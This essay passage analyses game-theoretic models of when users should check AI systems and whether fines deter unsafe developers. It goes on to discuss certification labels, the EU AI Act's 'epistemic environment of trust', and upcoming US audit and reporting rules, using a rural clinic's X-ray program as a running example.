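The published example lasts ten rounds. In each round, a safe system is worth 4 to a user who adopts it and an unsafe one is worth −0.8. Let k be the cost of a check. With a safe developer, a user who trusts after a good record makes 4.75 checks on average, three at the start and a quarter of the remaining seven. With an unsafe developer, she adopts once, finds the fault and stops adopting, but carries on checking. The average payoffs per round are:

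| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Check every time | 4 − k | −0.08 − k |
| Trust after a good record | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k |
| Distrust after a bad record | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k |

A developer earns 4 each round the user adopts its system. A safe developer pays 0.5 a round for safety, while an unsafe developer pays a fine whenever the user adopts its system.

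Whether a user should bother to check depends on how many developers are safe. If that share is s, adopting blindly beats trusting after a good record when:

0.475ks > (1 − s)(0.72 − k)

The left side is the cost of checking safe developers, which blind adoption avoids. The right side is what checking saves when developers are unsafe, minus the cost of the checks. When a check costs 0.1, blind adoption is better than trusting with occasional checks once about 93% of developers are safe. When a check costs 0.5, about 48% is enough. Above a cost of 0.72, blind adoption is better whatever the share of safe developers.

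That last result arises partly because a user who has found a developer unsafe still incurs the checking cost in every remaining round, even though developers in this game never change. If she stopped dealing with the developer after the first bad result, the thresholds would be about 94% at a checking cost of 0.1, 74% at 0.5 and 57% at 1. Occasional checks could then be worthwhile even when the cost is high. In either version, it makes sense for users to tolerate a larger share of unsafe developers as the checking cost rises.

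### Can fines do it alone?

When users and developers both adapt to each other, Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes:

| Users | Developers | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt nothing | Unsafe | Unsafe AI harms users |
| Adopt without checking | Unsafe | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the fine is less than the cost of safety |
| Adopt without checking | Safe | The fine is more than the cost of safety |

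Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulation alone is not enough and that the cost of checking must be low enough for users to check at least occasionally. Their own result is more favourable to regulation. If the fine is high enough, safe AI is stable even when nobody checks, and the size of the fine needed does not depend on the cost of checking.

In the model, an unsafe developer pays the fine every time a user adopts its system, as if someone always detected the fault. If regulators caught one case in ten, the fine would have to exceed 5 to outweigh a safety cost of 0.5. *Trust AI Regulation?* also gives a reason to doubt that regulators would keep looking for faults. The claim that regulation alone is insufficient therefore holds unless something makes regulators do their job, such as professional pride, a strict parliament or a newspaper.

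A high fine also does not guarantee that a population reaches the safe outcome. If unsafe AI is harmful, a state in which nobody adopts AI is stable too, and a population that starts with many unsafe developers may end up there. Users who check can help it reach the safe outcome, because they adopt safe systems and drop unsafe ones.

Even in the safe outcome, users who adopt AI out of habit would keep adopting it if the fines stopped. Under the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, only users who adopt it because of the fines have warranted trust.

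Users who check can also deter developers from building unsafe systems when fines are too low to do so. In the published example with a fine of only 0.1, developers still do better by being safe if more than about 11% of users check and the rest adopt blindly, because a user who checks drops an unsafe system after one round. But each user who checks would do better to stop, because checking takes effort and finds nothing while developers are safe. The clinics' shared record had the same problem, since each clinic gained by leaving the work to others.

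In simulations with this low fine, developers continued to develop safely when checks cost little. When a check cost 0.5, behavior cycled as users checked less, developers became unsafe, and users started checking more again. When a check cost 1, users did not go back to checking, developers stayed unsafe, and users stopped adopting. Safe development survived higher checking costs when the simulated users learned by trial and error instead of copying each other, because some of them kept trying strategies that involved checks. When users experimented often, 56% of developers remained safe even when a check cost 2.

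If a small minority of checkers can protect everyone, it makes sense to pay a few people to check for the rest. A consumer organisation could test chatbots in Swahili and publish the results, or a health ministry could pay one hospital to test X-ray programs for every clinic in the region. Either would be cheaper than expecting each nurse to run her own tests, and neither would depend on her willingness to keep checking a program that never seems to fail.

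### Does less checking mean more trust?

AI agents behave somewhat as the theory predicts. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often agents would pay to verify a teammate's work. When the more capable models could remember a teammate's good record, they checked that teammate 60–85% less than they did without memory. Smaller models hardly adjusted. After a failure, trust returned more slowly than it had first formed. Agents that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

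People also check less for reasons other than trust. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that users checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time or when the task did not interest them. Some did this deliberately, and others did not notice at the time. A researcher who only counted their checks would mistake some of this haste and boredom for trust.

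Checking does not always indicate distrust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) criticises the assumption that people check less as they trust more, and treats checking a chatbot as a routine. A pharmacist can recount tablets without suspecting the colleague who counted them first. If clinics made checks routine in this way, nurses might keep doing them even after years of safe results had given each nurse a reason to stop.

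The models also assume that every check reveals the truth. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance persisted. Some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. If checks often miss the fault, unsafe developers keep their customers for longer, and more than 11% of users must check to deter unsafe development.

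Telling people that AI can be wrong does little to make them check its output well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a study in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. More specific information seems to work better. In another study, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. A regulator could require developers to publish such descriptions.

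### Certification labels

A label could let users check a developer at a glance, but how much they learn from it depends on how often unsafe developers receive one. Suppose that 70% of developers are safe and that a certifier passes 95% of them. If it also passes 60% of unsafe developers, a label raises the chance that a developer is safe from 70% to only 79%. If it passes 10% of unsafe developers, the chance rises to 96%. With Bashir and colleagues' payoffs and a checking cost of 0.1, users can stop checking once that chance exceeds about 93%, so they should keep checking in the first case and can stop in the second.

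Most experiments on labels have tested whether they raise trust, and the results conflict. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. One group read nothing about the quality of its AI adviser. Another read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, had certified the AI adviser, and a third read that a mathematical proof had shown that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

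| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. News that the investment had gained or lost money affected trust much more, even though participants learned that the market had contributed to the result. The result of one investment is weaker evidence of an adviser's quality than a sound proof would be, yet people seem to have given it more weight.

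But the participants may have had good reason to ignore the certificate. Its description warned that certification did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, and anyone who took this seriously had little reason to invest more. The proof was potentially much better evidence, but few people can judge what a proof covers. People with the verified adviser felt they understood it better than those who had read nothing about theirs (3.30 out of 5 against 2.95), but the study did not test whether they actually understood it better.

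Who issues a label also matters. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system but raised it among people who trusted the issuer. People most wanted seals for mathematical verification, even though they understood these least. The interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) suggest that trust in a label depends on the credibility of the authority behind it. Interviewees had mixed views about companies that certify themselves.

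The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer found a clearer effect with a traffic-light label, which graded imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants from low to high trustworthiness. Higher grades increased people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and how much they thought it was worth. A graded label may work better than a seal because it can also show that a product is untrustworthy. Companies display a voluntary seal only on products that passed, so a shopper who sees no seal cannot tell whether the product failed or was never tested.

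Labels can also mislead people about what was tested. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which online shoppers mistook a seal for a website's business and security practices for a promise about the quality of its goods. A clinic could similarly mistake a program's data protection certificate for evidence that the program can read X-rays.

The products in Tausch's and Pfeuffer's experiments did not exist, so the experiments could not show whether people's trust in them was warranted. Researchers could test whether labels make reliance better founded by attaching them to real systems, including some that did not deserve them, and checking whether people chose the systems that performed better. They could then make a certifier less strict and check whether people noticed.

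### The EU AI Act as an environment of trust

Besides punishing developers and issuing labels, regulation can organise how people establish that an AI system is sound. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, argue that the Act creates an "epistemic environment of trust", an idea close to Goldberg's engineered environments. The Act divides the work of establishing that a system is sound among developers, the organisations that use it, national authorities and EU bodies. Users can then rely on "proxies of trustworthiness", which are legal requirements that vary with a system's risk. On this view, an opaque program may still deserve trust, because being able to explain its results is only one of several conditions for trust.

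Ho and Caals accept that the standard proxies will not be adequate everywhere, and they expect problems with real-world tests and "regulatory sandboxes", where developers try out new systems under supervision. For these settings they recommend what they call participatory trust, in which those involved cooperate more closely and new proxies emerge as regulators learn.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) criticise the Act for equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk and warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are. A regulator could reasonably accept the X-ray program because it does much more good than harm across Europe, but a clinic with many former miners, for whom the program works badly, would still be wrong to rely on it. Ho and Caals's account, like Goldberg's, can therefore justify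 reliance only on what someone has tested in conditions like the user's own.

Whether people can see the regulator at work may also matter. Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) recommends visible enforcement, more openness and a larger role for citizens. It cites a British report in which 82% of people felt more protected when they had heard of the regulator. Having heard of a regulator is poor evidence of protection. Published penalties are better evidence because they show that someone looked for offences and found some. The article also warns that companies often treat even large fines as a cost of doing business, as Bashir and colleagues' model would predict when breaking the rules costs less than following them.

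### What users can learn from the new rules

As of December 2026, most of the new audit and reporting duties had not taken effect. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). From 1 January 2027, New York will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of such models from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026,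 and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

Chatbot users in New York will be able to read how a chatbot's developer says it manages serious risks. They will probably learn little about whether the chatbot gives correct drug doses in Swahili, because the American rules concern developers' safety practices, not the accuracy of particular answers. The clinic will learn even less about its X-ray program, whose maker may be far too small for those rules to cover. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to what the clinic needs, but they do not apply yet.

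The penalties may also be too small to change what developers do. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. If compliance costs more than the fine a company expects to pay, the company will need another reason to comply, such as the risk of losing customers, who can respond only if they hear about the violation.

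Audits could help inform users and journalists, but the companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors. If strict and lenient auditors earn the same fees, *Trust AI Regulation?* gives reason to expect lenient ones to spread. If companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor, strict ones may earn less. Publishing each auditor's record would make it easier for users and journalists to tell strict auditors from lenient ones. The record could show how many companies the auditor had refused to pass, and how many of the companies it passed went on to have a serious incident.

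The clinic would learn more from a one-page statement of the conditions in which its own program was tested and how often it was wrong than from even a strict audit of a whole company.
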